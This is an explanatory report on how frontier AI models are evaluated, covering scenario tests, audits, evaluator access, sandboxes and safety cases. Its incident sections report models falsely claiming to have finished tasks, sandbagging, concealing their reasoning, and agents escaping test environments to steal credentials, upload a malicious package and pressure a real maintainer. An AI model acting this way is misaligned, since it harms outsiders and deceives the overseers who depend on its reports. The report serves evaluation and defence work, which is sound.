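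A filter that blocked everything would pass all these tests. Evaluators therefore also need to measure the false-alarm rate, which is how often the safeguards stop legitimate work. OpenAI's outside advisers on GPT-5.5 were concerned about false alarms because the same request can come from an attacker or from a company testing its own security.

Some safeguards protect against the model itself. Developers monitor the agents they use internally for signs of misbehaviour, and outsiders have begun testing those monitors by attacking them. METR's *Updates* describe two exercises in 2026, at Anthropic and at OpenAI. Each lasted three weeks and found new vulnerabilities. Rein (2026) adds in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that a misbehaving agent might tamper with the records reviewers rely on. Rein wants companies to treat an agent's transcripts as untrusted and to protect the logging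 software as they would any other critical security system.

### Scenario tests

An evaluator usually tests conduct by writing a scenario that gives the model a goal, some tools, a simulated workplace and an opportunity to do something its operator would not want. The evaluator runs the scenario many times, and people or another model grade the transcripts to measure how often the model misbehaves. A good test also has a control version without the temptation, which helps distinguish deliberate misconduct from ordinary mistakes.

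Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 a programming task that was impossible to complete. The model falsely reported finishing it in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for GPT-5.3 Codex. GPT-5.5 did nothing deceptive in any of Apollo's other tests of covert action, so a single average across all the tests would have hidden its high rate of false reports on the programming task.

Results also depend heavily on who writes the scenario. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a very hard or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Yet in late September AISI reported that, in simulations, Astra attacked the software supply chain without authorisation more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Both findings can be true, since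 the scenarios differed, but OpenAI had designed its test around a failure it already knew about and was working to fix. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects more generally that outsiders can't easily tell whether training has improved a model's conduct or only taught it to do well on the benchmarks.

AISI also accidentally obtained some evidence from outside a simulation during a cyber test in late July 2026, in which its agents had open internet access. Across 122 attempts, AISI found 19 instances of unauthorised action on the live internet, some directed at real people, according to the technical paper as quoted by Willison. AISI knows of no resulting harm, and it remains uncertain how far the model recognised that the people were real.

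Experts disagree about how much such incidents reveal. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, one says, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." The objection is that people had built these agents to find exploits and put them in flawed or permissive environments. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, replies that agents from several developers repeatedly chose routes their operators had not authorised. The objection is a good reason to include ordinary tasks in conduct tests, but it doesn't explain why an agent with a narrow assignment would target strangers.

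### Apollo's sandbagging test of GPT-5.5

Sandbagging would undermine capability tests as well as conduct tests, so Apollo tests for it directly. It gave GPT-5.5 a context in which high scores might lead the developer to remove an ability or block the model's release. Scoring below 50% could therefore help the model keep its abilities. GPT-5 did underperform to avoid losing capabilities when Apollo tested it in 2025, according to Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*.

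GPT-5.5 was the first OpenAI model Apollo had evaluated that did not sandbag on any of these tasks, but its written reasoning was less reassuring.

| Apollo's measurement | GPT-5.5 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the main sandbagging test, with a reason to score below 50% | 99.6% | |
| Accuracy on two other sets of questions, with the incentive | 100% | 100% without it |
| Samples in the main test with clear signs of evaluation awareness | 52% | 0% without the incentive |
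| Samples with such signs across Apollo's tests | 22.1% | 17.3% for GPT-5.4, 11.7% for GPT-5.3 Codex |

In some of its reasoning, GPT-5.5 explicitly called the exercise a "sandbagging/deception eval". Its good score could therefore mean either that it has no tendency to sandbag or that it recognised the test and gave the answers that would make it look trustworthy. Accuracy would be nearly perfect in both cases, so it can't be used to determine which explanation is correct.

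The 0% in the comparison condition indicates that the threatened consequence, rather than the questions alone, made the model suspicious. Apollo could not remove that consequence without also removing the temptation it wanted to study.

The result still has some value because GPT-5.5 also answered correctly in nearly all the samples where its reasoning showed no clear signs of recognising a test. Even if every wrong answer came from these samples, which made up 48% of the total, their error rate would be only about 0.8%. GPT-5.5 may still have recognised the test in those samples without saying so in its reasoning. Overall, Apollo found no evidence that GPT-5.5 posed a substantially higher risk from scheming than earlier models.

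Other evaluations have had the same problem. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* records that Apollo received an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026 and declined to give a formal assessment. Ivanov quotes Anthropic's explanation that Apollo saw no egregious misconduct, but saw so much evaluation awareness that it expected to learn little without substantial further experiments. Forkast reports that Apollo found signs of this awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort.

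### Reading the reasoning and the activations

Apollo could report the 52% only because it had access to GPT-5.5's reasoning traces, the text a model produces while working towards an answer. Traces can also help an evaluator tell a mistake from a deception, for example when a model writes in its trace that a file is missing and then invents the file's contents.

But traces are incomplete, and a fall in visible awareness can be misleading. Forkast reports that Apollo observed less of it in GPT-5.6 Sol than in an earlier model but declined to call this a clear improvement, because the awareness might have become harder to see. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol and includes less incriminating information. When testers told Astra to sandbag without getting caught, it succeeded. OpenAI stresses that Astra was following instructions and that it behaved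 better than Sol in other tests. Still, OpenAI safety researcher Tomek Korbak said he was "deeply worried" by the trend, Transformer reported, because there is not yet a good substitute for readable reasoning.

Activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text, are another possible source of evidence. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to recognise the pattern of activations that accompanies a particular concept, such as being in a test. They can then suppress the pattern and run the scenario again. If misconduct increases, the model's earlier good behaviour probably depended partly on recognising the test. Anthropic tried this on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and misconduct increased in some scenarios. But a probe may respond to something that merely resembles a test, and suppressing a pattern can disturb other behaviour. Apollo Research (2026)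 cites evaluation awareness as a reason to give evaluators access to model internals.

Evaluators can also make the scenario more realistic. In late 2025 AISI built simulated coding sessions that leading models, when asked, could barely distinguish from real ones. Newer models may be better at telling them apart, so evaluators would have to repeat that check with each release.

Results from conduct tests can be hard to interpret. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. The model's time horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR still found the overt misconduct somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had noticed and reported similar behaviour internally and would probably notice something worse. METR may become more worried if future models show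 much less misconduct, since those models might have learned to evade detection.

That is reasonable, but it means that neither misconduct nor its absence is enough to settle the question. An evaluator also needs to know how often the method would detect misconduct that a model was hiding.

### Automated and blind audits

Writing scenarios by hand is slow, so automated audits use a model to do it. A person supplies a short description of the conduct to look for, such as sabotaging safety research, and one model, the auditor, turns it into a scenario. The auditor plays the user and simulates the results of any tools, adjusting its approach as the model under test responds. A third model grades the transcript against a list of criteria. The audit produces a set of scores and leaves people with far fewer transcripts to read.

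In April 2026, AISI used Petri, Anthropic's open-source software for such audits, to test models for research sabotage. Clauday's *UK AISI Tested Whether Claude Models Sabotage Safety Research* reports that when models had to continue work already under way, Claude Mythos Preview sabotaged it in 7% of cases and the other models in 0% to 4%. In most of the cases where Mythos Preview sabotaged the work, its reasoning did not match what it did. AISI cautioned that evaluation awareness might have affected the results.

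These percentages measure how often misconduct appears in the transcripts, not how often the audit detects a bad model. Anthropic acknowledges that a simulated deployment never perfectly replicates a real one. For its main case studies, it chose transcripts in which the model had not mentioned being evaluated, but it says this is far from enough to rule out subtler awareness.

Researchers need models with known flaws to measure how well audits detect them. In a blind audit, one team trains a flaw into a model and gives the model to other teams without telling them what the flaw is. The auditors have a set amount of time and a set group of tools, and they submit a description of what they think is wrong. The organisers then compare each description with the actual flaw.

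In 2025, Anthropic had four teams investigate a model it had trained to pursue a hidden objective. Three teams identified the objective, but the fourth, which had no access to the model's internals or training data, did not. Anthropic later gave the same problem to an automated auditor, which solved it in 13% of runs, or 42% when the system pooled the findings of many parallel investigations. Another of Anthropic's automated auditors, which relied on conversation, found seven of ten planted behaviours.

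Three out of four is a small sample, and every team examined the same flawed model. Nobody audited a clean model, so the exercise could not produce a false-alarm rate. AISI's sandbagging exercise of December 2025 evaluated ten detection methods and did include clean models, but the auditors could not reliably tell them from the sandbagging ones. Some sandbagging models imitated a weaker model, which defeated tests based only on answers. Further training on a correct example did recover the hidden ability, but it sometimes improved clean models too, so an improvement was not proof of sandbagging.

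False alarms matter most when real flaws are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 models have a dangerous flaw, and an audit catches 42% of flawed models and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. (The 20 and the 5% are invented.) The audit would flag about 8 flawed models and 49 sound ones, so a flagged model would have about a one-in-seven chance of being flawed. A model that passed would still have a 1.2% chance of being flawed, down from 2% before the audit. Such an audit would help an evaluator choose which models to investigate further, but a pass would offer little reassurance.

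Planted flaws may also be easier or harder to find than those that arise in ordinary training, so the detection rate from a blind audit is direct evidence only about flaws that somebody knew how to plant.

### Rare behaviour

A model that handles millions of tasks could cause serious harm through behaviour too rare to appear in a test. The bound from the previous section can be made exact. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

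$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a model has no failures in 300 trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 1%. Reducing that bound to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. At a 1% failure rate, a model doing a million similar tasks a day would fail 10,000 times. The true rate could be far lower, but 300 trials are too few to establish that.

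Two things commonly make the bound too low. The trials may be variations on a few situations, like the task families in the previous section. If 300 runs came from 20 situations whose variants always had the same outcome, the bound would be 14%. The grader may also miss failures. If it catches half of them, a measured bound of 1% should be 2%.

Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that OpenAI's simulation of internal coding work produced 34 flags for more serious misconduct across 54,218 tasks for Astra, compared with 73 for Sol. The difference is too large to be plausibly due to chance. Astra's rate was about one flag per 1,600 tasks, so a test of 300 such tasks would have had an 83% chance of producing none. Although Astra received fewer of these flags in total, it received more than Sol for searching for credentials.

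Records of real use allow much larger samples, but someone has to find the failures in them. After discovering that Claude had reached the open internet during supposedly isolated cyber tests, Anthropic searched its transcripts for similar cases. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and nothing else as severe. Finding all four is encouraging, but a search that caught only 47% of such incidents would still have a 5% chance of doing so.

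Trials don't support claims about situations unlike those tested, however many are run. If the agent had a reasonable deadline and clear instructions in all 300 clean runs, those runs would not bound its failure rate when its task is impossible and the answers are on someone else's server.

### Investigating a model after an incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems to steal the answers to a cybersecurity benchmark. On 28 July, METR proposed that after such an incident, outside researchers investigate the model's propensities, meaning what it tends to do and under what conditions. Under the plan, described in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, companies would log incidents systematically, and independent researchers would lead the investigation of the most serious ones,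 or at least review it in depth.

Investigators would first establish which models took part, which safeguards were active and how the agents' reasoning developed. They would check whether the agents tried to deceive people or colluded with one another. They would then run the same models in similar situations to see whether the behaviour recurred, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

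Investigators would also look for causes by interviewing staff and using classifiers to search the training data for similar episodes, since training may have rewarded the behaviour. For a deeper inquiry, METR suggests retraining the model without parts of the data to see what changes. The investigators would then judge whether the developer's planned fix addresses the cause. METR expects a narrower investigation to establish the basic facts first, followed by a full one that takes weeks or months.

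Starting from a real incident avoids some of the guesswork in scenario tests, because the investigator knows that the situation can occur and that the model misbehaved in it. However, the incident does not give a failure rate. To estimate one, investigators must vary the situation and count how often the model misbehaves, which is again a scenario test. The training data of models trained after the incident may also include accounts of it.

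METR had an early chance to try part of this in August, when two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on a shared message board that OpenAI had not approved. A scenario test of one agent alone would not have revealed such coordination.

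## Giving evaluators access and safe places to test

How much an evaluator can find out depends on what the developer shares, as Apollo's test of GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's blind audit both showed. Most of what is worth sharing could also leak. The evaluator also has to run the model in an environment it can't escape, which proved difficult in 2026.

### What each form of access makes possible

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes access to the model from information about it and from the time allowed for testing. With black-box access, an evaluator sends prompts and reads the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals or the ability to train the model further, and white-box access gives full access to the internals. Brundage and colleagues ask for a further kind of access,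 to governance records and staff interviews.

| What the evaluator gets | Questions it helps answer | Main risk to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| The public interface, after release | What can an ordinary customer get from the product? | Little beyond what any customer poses |
| The same system before release | Do the safeguards hold well enough to release it? | Leaks about an unannounced product |
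| A version without refusals or filters | What could the model do for someone who got past the safeguards? | A stolen login gives the thief an unprotected model |
| Reasoning traces | Did the model fail, refuse or hold back? | Competitors could train their own models on the traces |
| Token probabilities and further training | How likely is a rare answer? Can training bring out a hidden ability? | Clues to the model's design, and recipes for defeating its safeguards |
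| Weights and internal activations | Does the model recognise the test? Does it have a backdoor? | Theft of the model |
| Training data | What dangerous material did the model learn from? Did it see the test questions? | Competitors could copy how the company selects data |
| Documents and staff interviews | Does the company do what it says it does? | Exposure of plans and security arrangements |

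Evaluators limited to the public interface can test a model only after its release. Refusals may also hide what the model can do, and rate limits may keep the sample small. A developer can solve these problems by giving evaluators black-box access before release, lifting the rate limits, and supplying a "helpful-only" model, a version without refusal training.

Evaluators want access to token probabilities as well as outputs because rare answers are hard to find by sampling. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and software then picks one. Suppose a model has a one in 10,000 chance of answering a question with a particular dangerous sentence. A tester who sees only the answers would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing that sentence once. With access to the probabilities, the tester could calculate the sentence's chance in a single pass by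 multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. This works only for one exact wording, and the model may have many ways to say the same thing.

The scores a model assigns to possible next tokens can also reveal trade secrets. The model computes these scores from a much shorter internal list of numbers, and anyone who collects enough complete sets of scores can work out how long that list is. Charnock and colleagues cite work from 2024 that recovered details of a model's size and architecture from the probabilities it returned.

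A developer can give evaluators white-box access without handing over a copy of the model. It can keep the weights on its own servers and let evaluators request activations through an interface, or invite them to its offices. Some questions need this level of access. Charnock and colleagues argue that a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input, is very hard to find without white-box access, even for someone who has the full training data.

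The information developers share with evaluators can be just as uneven. For one evaluation, OpenAI gave METR a statement that METR's findings did not contradict its own internal results. Such a statement reveals no secrets, but METR had to take it on trust. A fuller disclosure would include the internal reports and the transcripts behind them. For training data, a developer might list the topics it excluded, give the share of material with dangerous uses, or let evaluators run approved searches.

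Access and safe places to test don't help much if evaluators lack the time to use them. Apollo and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the EU's code of practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most models. In a week, evaluators can run the tests they already have, but they can rarely build new ones or repeat those that failed. With longer access, though, the developer may keep changing the model, so the version it releases differs from the one evaluators tested.

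Charnock and colleagues bundle these choices into three access levels. The lowest, black-box access with minimal information, might suit a minor update, and the highest, white-box access with comprehensive information, a large jump in capability. (These are separate from the AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues propose, which grade confidence in an audit.)

### Testing without showing the model or the questions

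Evaluators need to keep their test questions private, because a developer that sees them can train on them, deliberately or by accident. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that outsiders can't fully trust an evaluation unless it protects the evaluator's information as well as the developer's. Usually one side has had to give up some of that protection. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, describe the choice as handing over the questions or handing over the weights. Contracts and promises not to keep logs reduce the risk, but one side can't easily check that the other is keeping to them.

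OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, has worked on this since 2017. Its PySyft library lets a researcher propose a question about data on someone else's computers. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) explains that the data's owner approves the question and the researcher receives only the answer. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* describes using PySyft to examine a non-public training dataset held by EleutherAI, a research group.

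That arrangement protects the owner's data but shows the owner the researcher's question. When both sides have something to hide, they need a computer that neither can look inside. A secure enclave is a protected area of a processor that keeps data hidden even from whoever operates the machine. In 2024 AISI, Anthropic and OpenMined tried one out, using Nvidia's H100 chip, the first graphics processor to support this. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, give the steps:

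1. Each organisation put its real asset on its own server, along with a mock version that had the same format but invented contents. GPT-2, a public model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's model, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for AISI's confidential questions.
2. A researcher wrote the evaluation code using only the mock versions, and submitted it with rules on what could go in, what could come out and how the code could run.
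3. Both organisations read the code and signed it.
4. They checked the enclave through attestation, in which a key built into the hardware signs a record of each layer of software and an outside service verifies the signatures.
5. The servers sent the real assets to the enclave over an encrypted channel, and the enclave ran the model on the questions.
6. The researcher received the results, and the enclave shut down and erased what remained.

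Neither organisation had to give its asset to the other. The researcher could see the model's architecture, which was harmless with GPT-2 but would matter with an unreleased Claude model.

The method still requires some trust, though less than usual. It works even if the cloud operator (here Microsoft Azure) is dishonest, but only if the chip works as its maker says and the attestation service (here run by Nvidia and Microsoft) reports correctly. Researchers have broken earlier enclaves with side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from clues such as timing. Reviewers also have to notice if the code they are signing would print the questions in its results. Attestation of the software doesn't establish that the model in the enclave is the one the company sells.

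The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, of which computation took 1 minute and 11 seconds. People spent the rest agreeing on a five-question test while all on the same call. An evaluator who rewrites the code every day during a real assessment would have to repeat that approval each time.

In August 2026 Google DeepMind used PySyft in an evaluation where both sides had real secrets to protect. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that AVERI, the auditing institute where Brundage works, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unreleased prompts. They could not see the weights, and Google could not see the prompts or the responses. OpenMined acknowledges that the 2024 pilot had not achieved this. However, "frontier-class" overstates the capability of a small model from 2025, and the enclave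 ran on Google's own cloud, so the evaluators had to rely on the attestation. The pilots also tested only prompts and responses. An enclave could in principle run approved code on a model's activations and return a summary, which would be more useful for finding a backdoor.

### Inspect and other shared tools

An evaluator with access still needs software to run the tests. AISI released Inspect, the framework that METR now uses, in April 2024.

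An Inspect task has a dataset, a solver and a scorer. Each item in the dataset pairs an input with a target. In a hacking test, the input might be an instruction to find a password on a practice server, and the target is the password. The solver produces an answer from the input, and can be a single prompt or an agent that uses tools in a loop. The scorer compares the answer with the target by exact match, by running a program or by having another model grade it.

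Inspect can run an agent's commands in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the evaluator's own machine. Inspect also logs the messages, tool calls and scores, so someone who disagrees with the scoring can rescore the run without repeating it.

Because the parts are separate, an evaluator can replace the model on its own, or keep the model and try a stronger solver. A small organisation can also start with tests that others have written. AISI published dozens of such tests in November 2024 and has since added tools for building sandboxes and analysing transcripts.

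Sharing also spreads mistakes. If a scorer rejects correct answers because they end in a full stop, every organisation that uses it will underestimate every model, and comparing their results won't reveal the error. METR could detect small differences between Inspect and its older software because it had both. That is a good reason for the field to keep at least one independent alternative, even though maintaining two tools costs more. The tasks can have shared faults as well. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

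A sandbox can fail even if the model never escapes, for example by letting the model work out where it is. In April 2026 AISI put an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a sandbox on its research platform and tried to hide its location from it. The agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of the human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research. A model that can do this can easily tell that it is being tested.

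### When models under test attacked real systems

The clearest case of a shared fault came from Irregular, a security firm that tests models for several frontier developers. One of its scenarios asked a model to play a malicious employee and get into a company's production database. Irregular's engineers invented a name for the company and checked whether anyone was using it, but they missed a little-known real domain with the same name. The test environment also had unintended internet access. In a few runs, models looking for the fictional company found the real one and attacked it.

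After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. The company's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, across three scenarios, Claude had broken into the systems of a real organisation. The earliest incidents dated from April.

Four of the six runs involved the same company. Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials and accessed a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In each run, it identified the system as real but continued.

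In another scenario, Claude Mythos 5 found instructions telling a fictional company's staff to install a software package that didn't exist. It created an email account, registered with PyPI (the public library of Python software), and uploaded a malicious package under that name. In about an hour, 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials Claude stole and used. In the third scenario, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

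Anthropic's prompt had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet, and wrote that publishing the package would be wrong in that case. But it decided that the environment was staged, partly because the date on the systems was 2026. In July Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic still blamed operational security but added two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for a narrow task. The second account fits the evidence better, since a false prompt doesn't explain why Opus 4.7 continued after it had recognised the truth.

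Meta had the same problem with the same supplier, Irregular. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* reports that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model broke into a company and changed its internal systems. Meta confirmed the incident to Fortune (2026), and Willison (2026) quotes a spokesperson who attributed it to "a misconfiguration by Irregular". Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model also compromised an outside organisation while Irregular was testing it.

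Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the disclosures to one issue in a single scenario, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account of three scenarios. All three had open internet access, but the company name mattered in only one, so better name checks would not have fixed most of the problem. Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies and says its own staff could also have caught it.

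AISI's incident in late July had a different cause. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access so they could download tools, a risk it had judged acceptable with earlier models. AISI's *Incident Report* attributes 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions to Mythos 5 and the other two to GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to put malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. One agent also left messages on GitHub, a site for sharing code, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

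### Containment, logging and disclosure

A sealed network would have prevented the incidents at Irregular and AISI, but the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped one through a previously unknown vulnerability. Evaluators therefore need several layers of protection. Anthropic now asks outside organisations to adopt them when testing its unreleased models that have reduced cyber safeguards.

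By default, the sandbox may connect only to the model's own interface, and the evaluator checks this before every evaluation. The evaluator also asks the model to try to escape, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox, and to report if it succeeds. Staff confirm that the challenge has a solution, because agents given an impossible task tend to look for other ways to complete it. The prompt must give instructions ("You should not access the internet") and not make claims about the environment that may be false.

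Cutting off the internet makes tests less realistic. Irregular argues that some tests need internet access because real attackers have it. AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access each time, and it is building controls that allow only particular connections. Anthropic will consider exceptions, depending on whether it and the evaluator can reliably detect and stop a model that goes beyond its permitted limits.

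The incidents are hard to detect because hacking is expected in the logs of a hacking test. Irregular says they occur in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. At that rate, a monitor that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless runs would give staff about 100 false alarms to read for each real incident. A monitor works better if it is given a list of allowed targets. AISI had no monitor built to watch the evaluation as it ran. Three days after the behaviour began, its general security system detected data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour.

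Disclosure often depends on the evaluator, because victims may not know about an intrusion. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed it. Anthropic notified them three days after identifying the incidents and published its account three days after that. AISI told GitHub before it published. Irregular waited to publish until all the affected customers had made their own statements. That was considerate towards the customers, but it meant that other evaluators with similar environments got the details later.

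### METR's own security, and the argument over access

Attackers also target evaluators. In August, METR (2026) described two incidents that it considers near misses. In one of them, in March, a METR researcher was running agents on a personal cloud server, using an app written largely by AI. A flaw in the app silently disabled the login page. An attacker found the site and asked an agent for the key it used to access AI models, and the agent provided it. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits. METR was slow to notice because its own tests use huge amounts of computation and because the models' developer had provided the credits for free, so there was no bill to alert it.

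In May, after a tip-off, METR saw hackers probing its public systems, apparently for money and possibly to get into frontier models. They used agents to search for weaknesses and tried to trick staff into giving them passwords. During the same period, a bug in METR's public transcript viewer made unpublished data accessible. An independent researcher found and reported the bug. The hackers had tried the same entry point in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered it.

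METR keeps sensitive material, such as unreleased models and hidden reasoning, separate and believes nobody stole any of it. But some sensitive transcripts had ended up in the database behind the viewer by mistake. METR already tested and audited its security at least once a year, and it has since hired a head of security and moved its public applications away from its internal systems.

Incidents like these support the developers' case for limiting access. A model is easier to reach through an evaluator with a small security team than through the company that built it. An evaluator that works for several developers may also unintentionally pass know-how from one to another. Providing access also takes staff time, since someone has to build the interfaces, supervise the evaluators and answer their questions, often in the weeks before a launch.

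Charnock and colleagues reply that other industries have largely solved these problems. Companies give auditors accounts that expire, show each person only what their job requires and appoint one employee to coordinate the visit. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already share confidential information with financial auditors and potential buyers. They suggest showing the most sensitive material to only a few members of the audit team, on the company's premises.

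Charnock and colleagues also suggest that the benefits may outweigh the drawbacks because companies often agree to outside assessments that no law requires. This is a weak argument for deeper access, since companies have mostly agreed to shallow access. The published accounts of the 2026 incidents are more useful evidence, and none of them involves stolen weights, activations or training data. In the incidents at Anthropic and AISI, the harm came from running capable models without their usual filters, which evaluators with only black-box access can already do. However, few outsiders have ever had deeper access, so their clean record is still weak evidence.

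## Turning test results into a justified claim

Suppose novices who use a new model score 24% on a test of laboratory skills. That score alone is not enough to decide whether to release the model. To justify a release, someone also has to argue that the test resembles the dangerous work, that the testers got as much help from the model as a criminal would, and that 24% is low enough. Engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power set out arguments like this in a document called a safety case. Researchers and some developers have been adapting safety cases to frontier models.

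### The parts of a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given operational context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains that "safe enough" has to describe an outcome, so a developer hasn't made a safety case if it shows only that it followed a standard or used the best available tests. Because the argument is specific to a context, a safety case for a public chatbot doesn't cover the same model working as an agent inside the company.

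*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how to build such an argument for cyberattacks. It starts with a broad claim, such as "the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk", and works down to claims narrow enough to test. One method is decomposition, which splits a claim into parts, for example one for each kind of attacker and target. Another is substitution, which replaces a claim nobody can test directly with a testable one, so "the model can't help find security holes" becomes "the model fails this set of hole-finding exercises".

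Each step depends on a side-claim. A decomposition works only if the list of parts is complete, and a substitution works only if the exercises resemble real attacks. The template also lists defeaters, which are known reasons a claim might fail despite the evidence. For example, Goemans and colleagues want developers to watch for new kinds of attack after release and be ready to withdraw the model, but they list developers' strong incentives not to withdraw it as a defeater.

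The template uses an inability argument, meaning the model couldn't do the harm even without safeguards. If the model could do the harm, the developer has to argue for control (the safeguards would stop it) or trustworthiness (the model wouldn't do it). Inability is the simplest of these to argue, and most developers relied on it in 2024.

### A worked example

In an example with invented figures, a developer wants to claim that its model can't materially help a novice produce a dangerous virus. On the laboratory test, novices with only the internet score 20% and trained technicians score 40%. The developer sets its threshold at 40% because a novice who reached it would be performing like a technician. Novices with the model score 24%.

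| Step | What the developer claims | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | Releasing the model does not materially help a novice produce a dangerous virus | "Materially" has no agreed meaning |
| Risk model | The novice works alone, with ordinary equipment | Several novices work together, or pay someone to do the hardest part |
| Proxy task | Someone who scores below 40% can't do the real work | The test omits the step where the model helps most |
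| Result | Novices with the model scored 24% | Faulty questions or scoring |
| Elicitation | A real misuser would get little more out of the model than the test did | Weak elicitation, or sandbagging |

Suppose the testers gave the novices a plain chat window, and a month later a hobbyist publishes a harness that lets the model search the literature and check its own plans. Novices using the harness score 45%. The 24% is still an accurate record of the test, but the elicitation claim was false, so the result is no longer evidence of an upper limit on what a misuser could do. The top claim has lost its support, though it could still be true, because novices who score 45% on a test may still be unable to make a virus.

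Sandbagging defeats the same claim. If the model recognised the test and deliberately gave the novices poor advice, the score would again be 24%, but someone actually misusing the model might get better advice. Goemans and colleagues treat weak elicitation and sandbagging separately because the remedies differ. Better prompts, more tools and repeated attempts reduce weak elicitation, and a cautious threshold (say 30%) leaves some room for improvements the testers missed. Neither remedy is reliable against a model that underperforms however the testers ask, because nobody knows how much it is holding back.

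To address sandbagging, the template relies on training the model further with correct answers. Goemans and colleagues considered the problem hypothetical in 2024, but GPT-5 has since underperformed deliberately in Apollo's tests, so a safety case written now needs evidence against sandbagging. AISI found that such training can also improve honest models, so a higher score doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. This matters less for a safety case than for detecting sandbagging. If the score stays low after the training, the developer has a better argument that the model lacks the capability. If it rises for either reason, the developer has to explain why a misuser couldn't get the same improvement.

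The template treats each claim as true or false, though Goemans and colleagues suggest assigning probabilities in later versions. This could make a large difference. If the four lower claims in the example were independent and each had a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be only 66%.

### Evidence from a real laboratory

The developer could check the proxy-task claim by watching novices do laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that model how to build a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned about half to use only the internet. The rest could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. Four of the 77 people with AI completed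 the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

So few people finished that the trial leaves a wide range of possible effects. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. A developer could cite this as evidence that the models don't materially help novices if it had defined "materially" as tripling their chance of success, but not if it had defined it as doubling that chance. Some other results suggest that the models did help. The AI group got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored, and an analysis pooling all the tasks estimated a 1.4-fold improvement, though Hong and colleagues designed that analysis after seeing the results.

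Novices gained much more on computer-based biology tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, roughly quadrupling the odds of a correct answer. A low score on such tasks is still somewhat reassuring, because someone who can't plan the work probably can't carry it out, but a high score doesn't establish that the person could succeed in a laboratory.

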